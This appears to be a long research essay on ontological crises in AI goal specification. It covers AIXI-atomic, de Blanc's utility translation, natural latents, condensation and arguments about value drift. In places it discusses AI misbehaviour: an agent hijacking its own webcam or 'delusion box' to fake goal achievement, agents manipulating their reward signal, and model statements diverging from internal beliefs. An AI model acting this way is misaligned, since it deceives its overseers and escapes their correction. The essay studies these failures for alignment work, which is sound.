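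One could instead restrict the agent to hypotheses in which diamonds are easy to identify. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic. Its designers know chemistry but don't know about the atomic nucleus, and every hypothesis it considers is a universe of classical atoms. Each hypothesis labels carbon atoms as type 6 and lists the atoms each atom is bonded to, so the utility function can count diamond directly. To avoid a separate difficulty, the designers also specify how each simulated universe produces the agent's sensor readings. AIXI-atomic can then compute the expected amount of diamond for any action.

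Now the agent sees the results of quantum physics experiments. It can only consider universes made of classical atoms, and no simple universe of that kind would produce these results. Arbital argues that the simplest remaining hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to maximise diamond in the universe that contains the computer. It would place no value on diamonds in our world, because it would see them as part of the simulation. Arbital does not claim to know how such an agent would behave.

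In Arbital's terms, AIXI-atomic cares only about carbon atoms that are basic constituents of the world. This works as a description of its choices because of how expected utility is calculated. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's probability times the action's utility if that hypothesis is true. If the agent gives universes made of quarks zero probability, they add nothing to the sum. If it believes in them but gives everything in them the same utility, they add the same amount for every action. Either way, the agent ranks actions the same, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it disbelieves in our universe or is indifferent to it.

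### Can such an agent have a crisis at all?

One objection from the forums would eliminate most of de Blanc's problem. It holds that if an agent's prior (its initial probabilities) and its utility function use the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. As surprising observations accumulate, the agent will either become increasingly confused or, if its hypotheses are flexible enough, explain the observations in the old terms. Its utility function still applies in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to translate it.

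AIXI-atomic behaves as this objection predicts. Its hypotheses are flexible enough to include a computer that simulates quantum physics, and its formula for diamond always has an input. If its designers had limited the length and running time of its hypotheses severely enough to exclude that enormous computer, the agent would have predicted badly. The corridor shows what that kind of confusion might look like. An agent that can imagine only four cells will find that it takes four moves to cross them, and may conclude that its moves sometimes fail. "Third cell" still means something to the agent, but it doesn't correspond to any single place in the real corridor.

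So the objection is right about undefined goals, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted diamonds. The person who made it conceded that the utility function might no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended. The failure is now in how the agent's goal relates to the world rather than in its calculations, and the agent has no reason to look for it there.

The goal becomes undefined only if the world model changes and the utility function doesn't. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a household robot that collects loose change. Its world model consists of everyday objects until a prankster replaces it with one based on particle physics. The utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and without one the robot crashes, which is at least easy to notice.

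De Blanc's practical proposal avoids both outcomes if the designers can anticipate what the agent will learn. Before switching the agent on, they would give it a family of possible ontologies, write the utility function for one of them and translate it into all the others. The agent could then update its beliefs about which ontology was correct without losing its goal. But the family has to include the correct ontology, or one close to it, and the designers of AIXI-atomic could not have included nuclear physics.

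### Why rebinding decides questions of value

AIXI-atomic never rebinds "carbon" to nuclei with six protons, although common sense suggests it should. Arbital calls finding a rule for such rebinding the utility rebinding problem, and states that nobody has even a candidate formula. De Blanc's U∘φ is a candidate for small models, but Arbital's claim is true of anything as complicated as physics.

A formula might also give an answer where it ought to give none. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggests that it is much harder to learn that something in one's ontology isn't real than to learn that it isn't fundamental. Carbon atoms turned out to have parts, which one can describe. But if a man learns that he never had a sister, a more detailed description won't help him find her. De Blanc's φ doesn't distinguish these cases. It maps every new state to a mixture of old states, all of which had utilities,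 so even the goal of finding the sister comes out well defined.

Even when an old term has an obvious successor, there may be borderline cases such as carbon-14. De Blanc's method would probably count it as carbon, since it behaves like ordinary carbon in almost everything the old model could predict. Matching behaviour is a reasonable way to choose between translations when the aim is prediction, but here it also determines what has value. Someone who wanted the diamond to last a million years might object, because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen.

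Arbital's other example, which is harder to dismiss, is about people who are used to caring about whole human minds and then learn that minds have parts. A chimpanzee has some of these parts, including the ability to plan and some empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. People could agree on these facts and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee matters. Defining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle that question, and whoever wrote the definition might think they were only making a technical improvement.

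Arbital suggests splitting the problem in two. The first part is the formal question of how an agent would get from "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons" if carbon-12 were the only isotope. The second is recognising borderline cases and asking people about them. This seems sensible, and in the corridor the agent would only have needed to ask why the designer wanted the third cell. However, the agent must also know whom to ask. If its goal describes programmers as things made of classical atoms, the same discovery may confuse it about both diamonds and programmers.

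Wei Dai thinks that people mostly avoid rebinding. They keep their values attached to their everyday ontology of themselves, other people and objects, and use physics only when they need a better prediction, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts that this could continue in a world where people can copy or merge their minds, because the everyday ontology has no settled way to count those minds. A forum reader suggested building an agent that works the same way, free to use any model for prediction but allowed to assign value only in its original concepts. Such an agent would still need something like φ to translate the new models into the old concepts.

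### Goals about perceptions

If the trouble comes from defining the goal in terms of the world, one could define it in terms of the agent's observations instead. De Blanc points out that the set of possible observation sequences stays the same when the ontology changes. For AIXI, a utility function takes a history of actions and observations and returns a number. Every world model has to predict observations, so the agent can evaluate the goal with any model and doesn't need φ.

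Such goals can express more than they first appear to. In the corridor, the second and third cells look the same, so no single observation identifies the third, but a history can. "Move right twice after seeing the left end" picks out the third cell of the old corridor, and so does "move left once after seeing the right end". In the new corridor, the first instruction leads to cell 3 and the second to cell 4. A designer who writes the goal this way must choose between the two instructions in advance, without knowing whether the choice will matter. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, but they are still functions of such histories.

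The drawback is that the agent may achieve the goal by changing what it perceives. In Arbital's example, an AIXI whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds builds a machine to take over its webcam and show them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), also by Hibbard, discusses the same problem in terms of a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. De Blanc rejects rewards for a related reason. Designers care about changes in the world, any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. The approach also relies on the observations staying the same, and new hardware, such as a better camera, can change them.

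Hibbard's remedy is to base utility on the agent's model of the world. He wants his dogs to be well, for example, and judges this by his mental model of them rather than by what he happens to see, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate. Formally, the agent infers a model from its history, then averages the utilities of the possible sequences of the model's hidden states, weighted by their probabilities. The agent then has no reason to enter the delusion box, because its model predicts that doing so would change what it sees without helping the dogs.

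But the agent learned this model itself, and there is no guarantee that any part of it corresponds to a dog. Even if some part does, the agent revises the model as its history grows, and the utility function has to identify dogs in the model again after each revision. A purely perceptual goal avoids the ontological crisis only because it no longer refers to the outside world, and that reference was what made the goal worth having.

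### Systems with no written utility function

Nobody has written a utility function over the states of a language model's world model, so there is nothing to multiply by φ. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model in at least a limited sense. One can reconstruct approximate probabilities for how the agent's actions change the environment from its choices alone. But these probabilities are defined over environmental states that the mathematician has already listed, so the theorem doesn't identify the concepts the agent uses internally, which are the ones a learned goal has to attach to.

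A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the diamond maximiser is a misleading example because it tempts people to write the world model and the definition of diamond by hand, which everyone agrees is a dead end. An agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could reuse the same learning process after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust without any special step. The commenter still accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

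The argument is convincing for ordinary cases. Physicists can still solve a school mechanics problem without thinking about relativity, and a capable AI system could presumably talk to people in their own terms while using different ones itself. But this is evidence only that the system could translate, not that it would have a reason to act on one translation rather than another. Learning from examples wouldn't settle the borderline cases either. If everyone who taught the agent the word "carbon" did so before the discovery of isotopes, none of them could have told it what to do about carbon-14.

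*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a forum post, describes a much more pessimistic view that it attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. On this view, AI systems have internal ontologies that are alien to ours and become more so as the systems grow more powerful. A human goal would have to keep its meaning when translated into such an ontology, and also while a very capable agent pursued it as hard as it could. A small error would matter more then, because the agent would be looking for extreme cases. In the corridor, a translation error puts the agent only one cell from where it should be, but the agent has just five cells to choose from.

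The translation is likely to be better if some concepts, such as those based on natural latents, reappear in very different ontologies. Researchers could also train a system to translate from examples, though it might fail on cases unlike them. Neither removes the ambiguity in the corridor example, where both ontologies were completely known.

The same ambiguity affects the AI researcher that has to make a model honest. Each of the three finer concepts that replaced belief can apply to a claim or not, which gives eight combinations. The translation into the old concept is clear when all three apply or none do. De Blanc's criterion would decide the other six combinations by how well each translation predicted the old observations. If those observations were mostly of what models said when nobody pressed them, the translation would tend to follow the model's unpressured answer, even if the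 person who asked for honesty was more worried about how the model acts.

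## Theory: which concepts survive a change of ontology

De Blanc's agent translates its goal after its ontology has changed, and it has to accept the best translation it can find. Its designers would be better off knowing beforehand which concepts they could recover from any later ontology. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that identifies such concepts, though only under certain assumptions about the later ontology.

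### Two models of the same observations

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of two thermometers in one room. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every pair of readings, but they explain the readings with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent, Λᴬ, might be the temperature of the room, while Bob's, Λᴮ, might be a list of the energy of every molecule in it.

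Alice's latent Λᴬ is translatable into Bob's ontology if it is a function of his latent Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew Λᴮ could work out Λᴬ. This goes in one direction only. For example, the energies of the molecules determine the temperature, but knowing the temperature isn't enough to work out the energy of any particular molecule.

The theorem uses two conditions on a latent Λ:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who already knows the temperature, a slightly high reading on one thermometer is no evidence about the other.
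- Redundancy: each observation determines Λ on its own, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either thermometer is enough to find the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. They assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, because a model that doesn't explain why the two readings are correlated is unfinished. They prove that Alice can be sure of translating her latent into Bob's ontology, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

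The "if" part has a short proof in the exact case. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's, which makes Alice's latent a function of Bob's.

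For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is allowed, because someone who knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's latent is then translatable only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each person's latent is a function of the other's. They have the same concept, perhaps under different names.

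### One shared bit

Suppose someone tosses three fair coins, a, b and c. X₁ consists of c and a, and X₂ consists of c and b. The shared bit c is a natural latent because either observation is enough to determine it, and the two observations are independent given c.

Bob might use a latent with four values, which he calls red, green, blue and yellow, one for each combination of c and a. Alice can recover c by finding out which two colours go with heads. Any latent Bob uses has to determine c, because otherwise the two observations would still be correlated given that latent, and it wouldn't mediate between them. If Alice had used the pair (c, a) as her latent, she would have had no guarantee of recovering it from Bob's, because Bob might use c alone, and nobody can work out a from c.

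Real observations contain errors, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains on average for someone who knows B. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either observation leaves, and let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once Bob's latent is known. Then:

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

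Now suppose X₂ records c wrongly 5 per cent of the time, while X₁ still records it perfectly. The uncertainty about c given X₂ is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the theorem guarantees only that it leaves at most 0.57 bits of uncertainty about c, out of the original one bit. Counting the two observations' errors separately lowers this bound to 0.29 bits.

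That loss can happen. Bob might use the version of c that X₂ records, errors included, and this latent also mediates. His concept then differs from Alice's in one case out of twenty. Since their predictions are identical, no further data on X₁ and X₂ would show that either had the wrong concept. If both observations recorded c with an 11 per cent error rate, the bound would reach a full bit, so it would no longer guarantee anything.

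The errors can be much smaller when each observation contains a lot of data. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. Knowing either batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side won the other, so the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

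Temperature resembles the coin's bias, because any reasonably large portion of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of it. This helps de Blanc's agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the agent's quantum theory explains why thermometers in different places agree, that theory determines the temperature, at least approximately, whether or not it treats atoms as basic.

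### A case with no natural latent

Two observations can be closely connected without having a natural latent. For example, a bus might run on a circular route with twelve stops. X₁ is the last stop it has passed as of noon. X₂ is the last stop it has passed as of a minute later, which is equally likely to be the same stop or the next one. Each observation gives about 2.6 bits of information about the other.

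A natural latent would have to be a label that each observation determines on its own. If the bus is at stop 1 at noon, it may be at stop 1 or stop 2 a minute later, so stops 1 and 2 need the same label in the later observation. If it starts at stop 2, the same is true of stops 2 and 3. Continuing round the route gives every stop the same label, so the label can't explain how the two observations are related.

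Approximate labels don't help much. Suppose Alice divides the route into a northern and a southern half. X₂ nearly always reveals which half the bus was in at noon, but knowing the half leaves about 1.75 bits of the connection unexplained. A label that gives the exact stop at noon explains the whole connection, but X₂ leaves a full bit of uncertainty about that label. Bob could just as reasonably divide the route into east and west, and Alice's "north" would then have no good translation into his terms.

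### When research changes the predictions

Alice and Bob must make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. The approximate version relaxes mediation and redundancy but still requires identical predictions.

Some ontology shifts meet this condition. An agent may find a more efficient way to represent familiar things without changing its predictions. A new theory may also differ from the old one only outside the old one's domain. Wentworth and Lorell's example is general relativity, which has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. They suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept is likely to survive theories that nobody has thought of yet. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new one explains all the interactions between those parts, then natural latents over those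 parts will survive in the new theory.

But research often changes the predictions a concept depends on. Suppose Alice believes that both observations record c perfectly, while Bob has looked at more data and found the 5 per cent error. In Alice's model, c is an exact natural latent. Bob's model has two variables, one for each record, and Alice never specified which she meant by c because she thought they couldn't differ.

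The concept of belief in the honesty example splits in the same way. If a model's unpressured answers, its internal representations and the assumptions it acts on always agreed, belief would be a natural latent over them. The AI researcher replaces the concept because it finds that the three sometimes disagree, and the same finding removes the guarantee. The old concept still works in most cases, but someone worried about deception may care mainly about the cases where it fails.

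The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Classical and quantum theories of a gas don't describe its small-scale states in the same terms, so X₁ and X₂ would have to be something like thermometer readings, which both theories predict. The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't limit how complicated it is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

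### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation is another account of when two agents will have the same concepts. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible.

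Ordinary compression would put everything into one short file, but the clerk would then have to fetch and unpack the whole file to answer any question. Condensation keeps information in separate pieces, so the clerk needs only a few of them to answer a typical question. Demski (2026) calls this property "local relevance" in *Condensation and Relevance*.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A coin toss determines whether the topic is animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic takes one bit, and so does the choice of each word within it. The cost of a question, in bits, depends on where one stores the topic:

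| Where the topic is stored | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| With word 1, and once for words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Once for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last row is the best possible, because each figure equals the amount of information in the answer. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. He proves that if two people organise the same data almost perfectly, their concepts must approximately correspond. The correspondence applies to the information at a given level combined with everything above it, so one person may store something at a slightly higher level than the other does.

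The two theories agree in this example. The topic is also a natural latent, because any one of the words reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. The theories disagree when only some of the observations share a piece of information. Suppose words 1 and 2 are always both singular or both plural, while word 3 is always singular. No natural latent covers all three words, because the topic doesn't explain why the first two match in number, and word 3 doesn't reveal that number. Condensation handles this by storing the number in a notebook with tags for words 1 and 2.

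Condensation also allows concepts that aren't definable in the old vocabulary. Demski points out that the new latents may contain information that the original variables don't, which could represent learning that there is more to the world than one thought.

However, it fails for two fair coins and a lamp that lights up when they match. Any two of these determine the third, but no single one is evidence about any other. If the clerk keeps a separate notebook for each, answering a question about all three takes three bits when two should be enough. If the clerk keeps notebooks for the coins only, a question about the lamp takes two bits instead of one. There is no natural latent here either.

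Concepts may also correspond more loosely than one to one. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, considers a random walk, in which a value goes up or down by one at each step. One person summarises the walk by recording its value halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another does the same but divides the walk at slightly different times. The entries in their two lists don't match exactly, but a few entries from one list are enough to estimate an entry in the other fairly well. A goal that used one of the first person's concepts would then translate into a combination of several of the second's, which would be inconvenient but would keep most of the goal's meaning.

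Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective. Eisenstat expects agents to share concepts without there being one right way to represent the world. Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this view, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of concepts. But that set depends on the questions at the information desk. An AI researcher and the person who gave it a goal may have very different questions, and if they do, the agreement theorem doesn't apply to them. Like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the agreement theorem also doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

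There is little evidence yet on how condensation works in practice. Kirchner used it to score concepts extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. He compared three ways of extracting them: a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's internal state with a few active features at a time; principal component analysis, a standard statistical method; and directions chosen at random. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. But when the shared concept was a choice among fifty words, principal component analysis scored best, because the sparse autoencoder used a separate feature for each word. Kirchner has not tested whether two sets of concepts with good scores agree, which is the part of the theory that would matter most for translating goals.

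### Would advanced AI systems have alien concepts?

Both theorems describe what follows if agents organise their models in certain ways. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about what agents will actually do. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post arguing against it, summarises it as the claim that some simplified descriptions of the world are useful enough for prediction that many kinds of cognitive system will converge on them.

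Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this of natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that fully explains the connection between the observations, so it suits a system that can't pass on much information. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so it is useful to a system that must work with missing inputs. They also mention that different neural networks seem to develop similar representations, and that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already identified the likely meanings.

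In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. On the pessimistic view he attributes to Yudkowsky, an AI that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the concept and might replace us with something that fitted it better. Wentworth adds that, on this view, a faithful translation of the human concept would realistically exist but be very long, so anyone trying to give the AI the goal would need extreme precision. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 per cent.

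Yudkowsky's reply was more specific than the view Wentworth had described. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they are about actions, and most when they are what he calls reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internals. His example is "easy to understand". An AI with nothing like effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. He thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) are both heavily reflective.

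This fits the theorem rather well. Electrons leave traces in many separate observations that both people and AI systems can make, but an AI can't observe a person's sense of effort as that person does. The AI still has to predict people, though, because they are part of its environment. One reader argued that an efficient model of anything that depends on human behaviour would therefore represent human values fairly explicitly, but did not think this gave the AI any reason to adopt them.

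Wentworth answered the point about reflective concepts a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as a person does. But he thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for predicting humans, though he wasn't confident. The two positions are therefore closer than the original post suggested. Both allow that an AI may have a concept of what humans find easy, but don't expect it to apply that concept to its own thinking. A goal such as "write a proof that is easy for people to understand" depends on the concept of what humans find easy.

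Another reader rejected the hypothesis, arguing that predictions made with people's ontology can only be so accurate, and that a powerful AI would need a different ontology to do much better. The AI could still understand people by modelling their flawed ontology. This objection has force because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover this case, in which the two agents make different predictions.

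A third objection, against the pessimists, was that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't learn from human textbooks and would have to redo centuries of experiments. This is a good reason to doubt a complete mismatch, at least for systems that learn largely from human writing. But it doesn't rule out a mismatch in reflective concepts, since an AI could learn chemistry from a textbook without them.

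Wentworth also described an AI that models the whole world in terms of quantum fields. It simulates people, so its model contains them in a sense, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. If someone told it to improve a company in a way people would accept, its notions of "company" and "accept" might differ from ours in unfamiliar situations. A reader replied that the AI could predict whether people would say something counted as the company. Wentworth said that he was playing devil's advocate and that his own best guess was close to the reader's. The theorem doesn't settle which view is right, because it shows only that such a model would determine the natural latents, and the pessimist's worry is about how long the translation would be.

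### Honesty, harm and consent

Goals in alignment research tend to use words like "honest", "harmed" and "consent", which are less likely than "temperature" to name natural latents.

Some harms come close, such as a broken leg, which an X-ray and the way the person walks will each reveal. But being harmed usually means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, and that difference may leave no trace. If a manager quietly withdraws a job offer before the candidate hears of it, nothing in the candidate's life reveals the loss, so redundancy fails. Two observers could also agree on everything that happened but disagree about whether the manager harmed the candidate, because they have different views of what the candidate was entitled to expect.

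Consent is partly public, in that a signature on a form is a fact much like "marriage", which someone in the discussion of Wentworth's post gave as an example of a concept that isn't reflective. But the signature doesn't show whether a patient understood the operation, and her own account a week later may not either, because she may have forgotten what the surgeon told her. Mediation is also doubtful, because among patients who consented, those who had a longer talk with the surgeon will probably have both fuller notes on file and better memories of the talk. A finer concept, such as how well the patient understood each risk, might explain more of this correlation, but then someone has to decide how much understanding is enough.

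An AI could learn to predict where people would draw that line. This would help a lot in familiar cases, where people's verdicts are observations the AI has to explain. It would help less with new kinds of cases on which people have no settled verdict, and research is a good way to find such cases.

Honesty depends on belief. For belief to be a natural latent, a model's statements, internal representation of what is true, and actions would have to agree, and experiments have already shown that some of these can differ. In the role-playing study by Sturgeon and colleagues, a statement made in character was often poor evidence of what the model internally represented as true. Statements made out of character may be better evidence. If they nearly always match the model's internal representation and actions, "belief" could still be an approximate natural latent over ordinary conversations. Researchers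 can measure how often they match, and the result may differ between models.

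## Argument: whether learning new concepts changes what an agent wants

Research produces cases on which people have no settled view. An agent that encounters one might leave it alone, ask somebody, or decide for itself. Only an agent that decides for itself seems to have acquired a new want. In 2022 the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked whether a mind could gain a lot of understanding without also gaining new values. He gave several reasons to doubt that it could, one of them specifically about ontology shifts.

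### Benson-Tilsen's argument from language

By an agent's "language" Benson-Tilsen means its whole stock of concepts, which is to say its ontology. One can set out his argument in five steps:

1. An agent's values are the directions in which it reliably pushes the world, so they depend on which worlds it regards as possible.
2. The agent's language determines which worlds it can conceive of.
3. When the agent integrates new understanding, so that the rest of its thinking can draw on it, its language changes.
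4. The agent may be able to translate its old values into the new language, but the translation can leave free choices.
5. However the agent makes those choices, it ends up with preferences that it didn't have before.

Benson-Tilsen asserts the first four steps but is unsure about the fifth. He says it is unclear whether integrated understanding implies a change in values, because nothing obviously forces the agent to have an opinion about every new possibility.

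The fourth step is also a fairly weak claim, since it requires only that a translation can leave free choices. An agent whose goal is about a natural latent such as temperature may have no choice to make. The fifth step covers two different situations, and only the second threatens a goal that the agent already had. In the first, a woman with two children has a third and gains a preference about the third child's welfare, but her wishes for the other two needn't change. In the second, a farmer who has always meant to leave his land to his children learns that one of them isn't biologically his. He has to decide whether his old intention was about biology or upbringing, and that child's inheritance depends on his answer.

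In *Ah Motiva 2*, a November 2025 essay, Benson-Tilsen adds that valuing something requires being able to refer to it. To like blueberries, he has to know what they are, and he learned that by using his eyes and hands. His liking for them is therefore spread over many parts of his mind, and learning could alter any of them. But he grants that with different, equally versatile hands he would have learned to refer to blueberries about as well. This suggests that much of the machinery behind a value can change without changing what the person values.

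### Drift or conflict

Benson-Tilsen then argues that an agent that learns a great deal must accept a lot of value drift or a lot of conflict. If the agent completely integrates new understanding, its values have shifted. If it hardly integrates the understanding at all, the understanding comes with a separate agency that conflicts with the agent.

He argues that a body of understanding can act as an agency, partly because the rest of the mind has to take advice from it and cannot easily check that the advice is neutral. The mind could check by rediscovering the same thing independently, as one might derive the laws of electrical circuits from scratch, but this takes a lot of work, and some choices in how to understand a subject may escape such checks. He also argues that people who want to solve a hard problem without understanding it themselves can run a program that searches for solutions.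 The more new understanding a program finds, the more likely it is to be able to find more, and a program that can keep doing so almost without limit is a mind with aims of its own.

Much of this depends on his essay's very broad use of the word "values" to cover any kind of control, and he acknowledges that his terms are loose. A weather forecast influences when a farmer harvests, but it doesn't want anything. DreamCoder worked out a general form for inverse-square laws without conflicting with anyone. The argument about search is more worrying, but it is a conjecture about very capable programs and doesn't apply to every source of unfamiliar ideas.

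In 2023 Benson-Tilsen argued that the people watching such a mind value it for understanding things they don't, which is also why they can't follow its thinking. Knowing its goal may not be enough, since an agent with the same goal can behave very differently after it changes how it makes decisions. He concluded that if the mind has to work for a long time without correction, people need to know beforehand what its ultimate aims are and that they are stable.

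*Ah Motiva 2* describes a kind of value that might avoid the dilemma. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to decide new issues, including ones nobody has thought of. This "process value" doesn't need a list of possible worlds, so it can carry over into new concepts. Benson-Tilsen warns that it will last only if the process can absorb what is new. A parliament that can't understand a powerful technology may lose control to people who can. Nobody knows in advance what the process will decide, either. A laboratory could have a panel settle what "belief" means whenever researchers revise the concept, but this wouldn't guarantee that models stayed honest in the sense the laboratory originally cared about.

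### Acting only on consequences with a clear old meaning

Benson-Tilsen answers his own doubt about the fifth step with a rule for using new concepts conservatively. The agent keeps its old values and uses its new understanding to propose actions. It takes a proposed action only if the predicted consequences, as described in its new concepts, are also unambiguous in its old ones.

Suppose the AI researcher that replaced "belief" with three finer concepts (a model's unpressured answer, its internal representation of what is true, and the assumption it acts on) has to decide whether to adopt a training method that makes a model's statements match the internal representation. Some statements that used to match none of the three now match them all, which is a clear gain in honesty. Others used to match the unpressured answer and the assumption the model acts on, but now match only the internal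 representation, and the old concept of belief doesn't settle whether they have become more honest or less. Under the rule, the researcher can't adopt the method on its own authority. This protects the goal, because adopting the method would amount to redefining honesty as agreement with the internal representation.

How much research this would block depends on how strictly one reads "unambiguous". With eight possible combinations of matches, a statement can change from one to another in 8 × 7 = 56 ways. If only "matches all three" and "matches none" have a clear old meaning, the researcher can evaluate just two of the 56 changes. A more lenient reading would count a change as an improvement if it adds matches and removes none, and as a loss if it does the reverse. The researcher could then evaluate 38 changes, leaving 18 ambiguous. But this reading assumes that an extra match never makes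 a statement less honest, which is a small judgement about what honesty is.

Ambiguous changes will be rare if the three concepts nearly always agree in practice, but a training method changes many statements at once. If each change has a 1 per cent chance of being ambiguous, independently of the others, a method that changes a hundred statements has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one ambiguous change. A rule that required every consequence to be clear would therefore block nearly two thirds of such methods. A more practical rule would accept a method that is a net improvement on every reading of the ambiguous cases. A method with sixty clear gains and one ambiguous change would pass if all statements mattered equally, but might not if the ambiguous change concerned a dangerous deception.

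Exploratory research would also be harder to justify. The researcher could describe in old terms what an experiment would use, such as forty hours of computing. But if the only benefit is an answer to a question that nobody can state without the new concepts, the researcher wouldn't count that benefit and would never judge the experiment worthwhile. People would have to set aside resources for experiments that are clearly harmless, even if they aren't clearly useful.

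The rule also depends on an honest description of the consequences, which the agent writes using its new concepts. Someone who knows only the old concepts would see no ambiguity in "The model now says what it believes more often" and could not tell that the researcher measured belief by the internal representation alone.

### Ideas that build on one another

In January 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued that an agent that keeps changing its ontology is a harder problem than one that changes it once. An agent that changed it once could stop while people checked the translation of its goal. Byrnes breaks open-ended progress into generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and building new ideas on those that survive. His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics,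 although nobody gave them new data.

Selection can come from an outside test, such as a program that checks proofs, or from what Byrnes calls discernment, the sense that an idea is plausible and coherent. Discernment matters more for his argument because it also works in fields without a reliable outside test, such as philosophy and business strategy, and because people can improve it with practice. An AI with all three ingredients would repeatedly give itself new concepts and options. Its motivation would have to survive every one of these changes, and nobody could list them in advance because they would come from the AI's own work.

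If an agent translated its goal from the previous version each time its concepts changed, translation errors could build up. Going back to the original instruction each time would avoid some of this buildup, but the agent would still have to interpret the instruction using its current concepts.

When Byrnes wrote, he thought no publicly available AI had the full combination to any significant degree. Language models could judge whether an idea was plausible, but anything they worked out lasted only as long as the text they were processing, unless people trained them further. People therefore had to do most of the selection and accumulation.

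By late 2026 this was no longer true of research with a trusted score. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers built on their own results for up to 48 hours without anybody choosing the next step. That counts against Byrnes's expectation that AI would remain only a helpful tool for alignment research until it had the full combination. But people still supplied the problems and the tests, and Cao and Yang's top level, L3, still had no systems in it. So Byrnes's premise still seems to hold for the kind of progress he cared about most, in which an AI relies on its own judgement and keeps what it learns indefinitely. This covers only published systems, and Byrnes had already allowed in 2025 that unreleased ones might be further ahead.

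### Why novel science strains a trained goal

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that current training methods can't train a goal thoroughly enough to survive the learning of new concepts in an AI that carries out science on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so the AI would have to learn facts and skills that nobody had when it was trained. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations.

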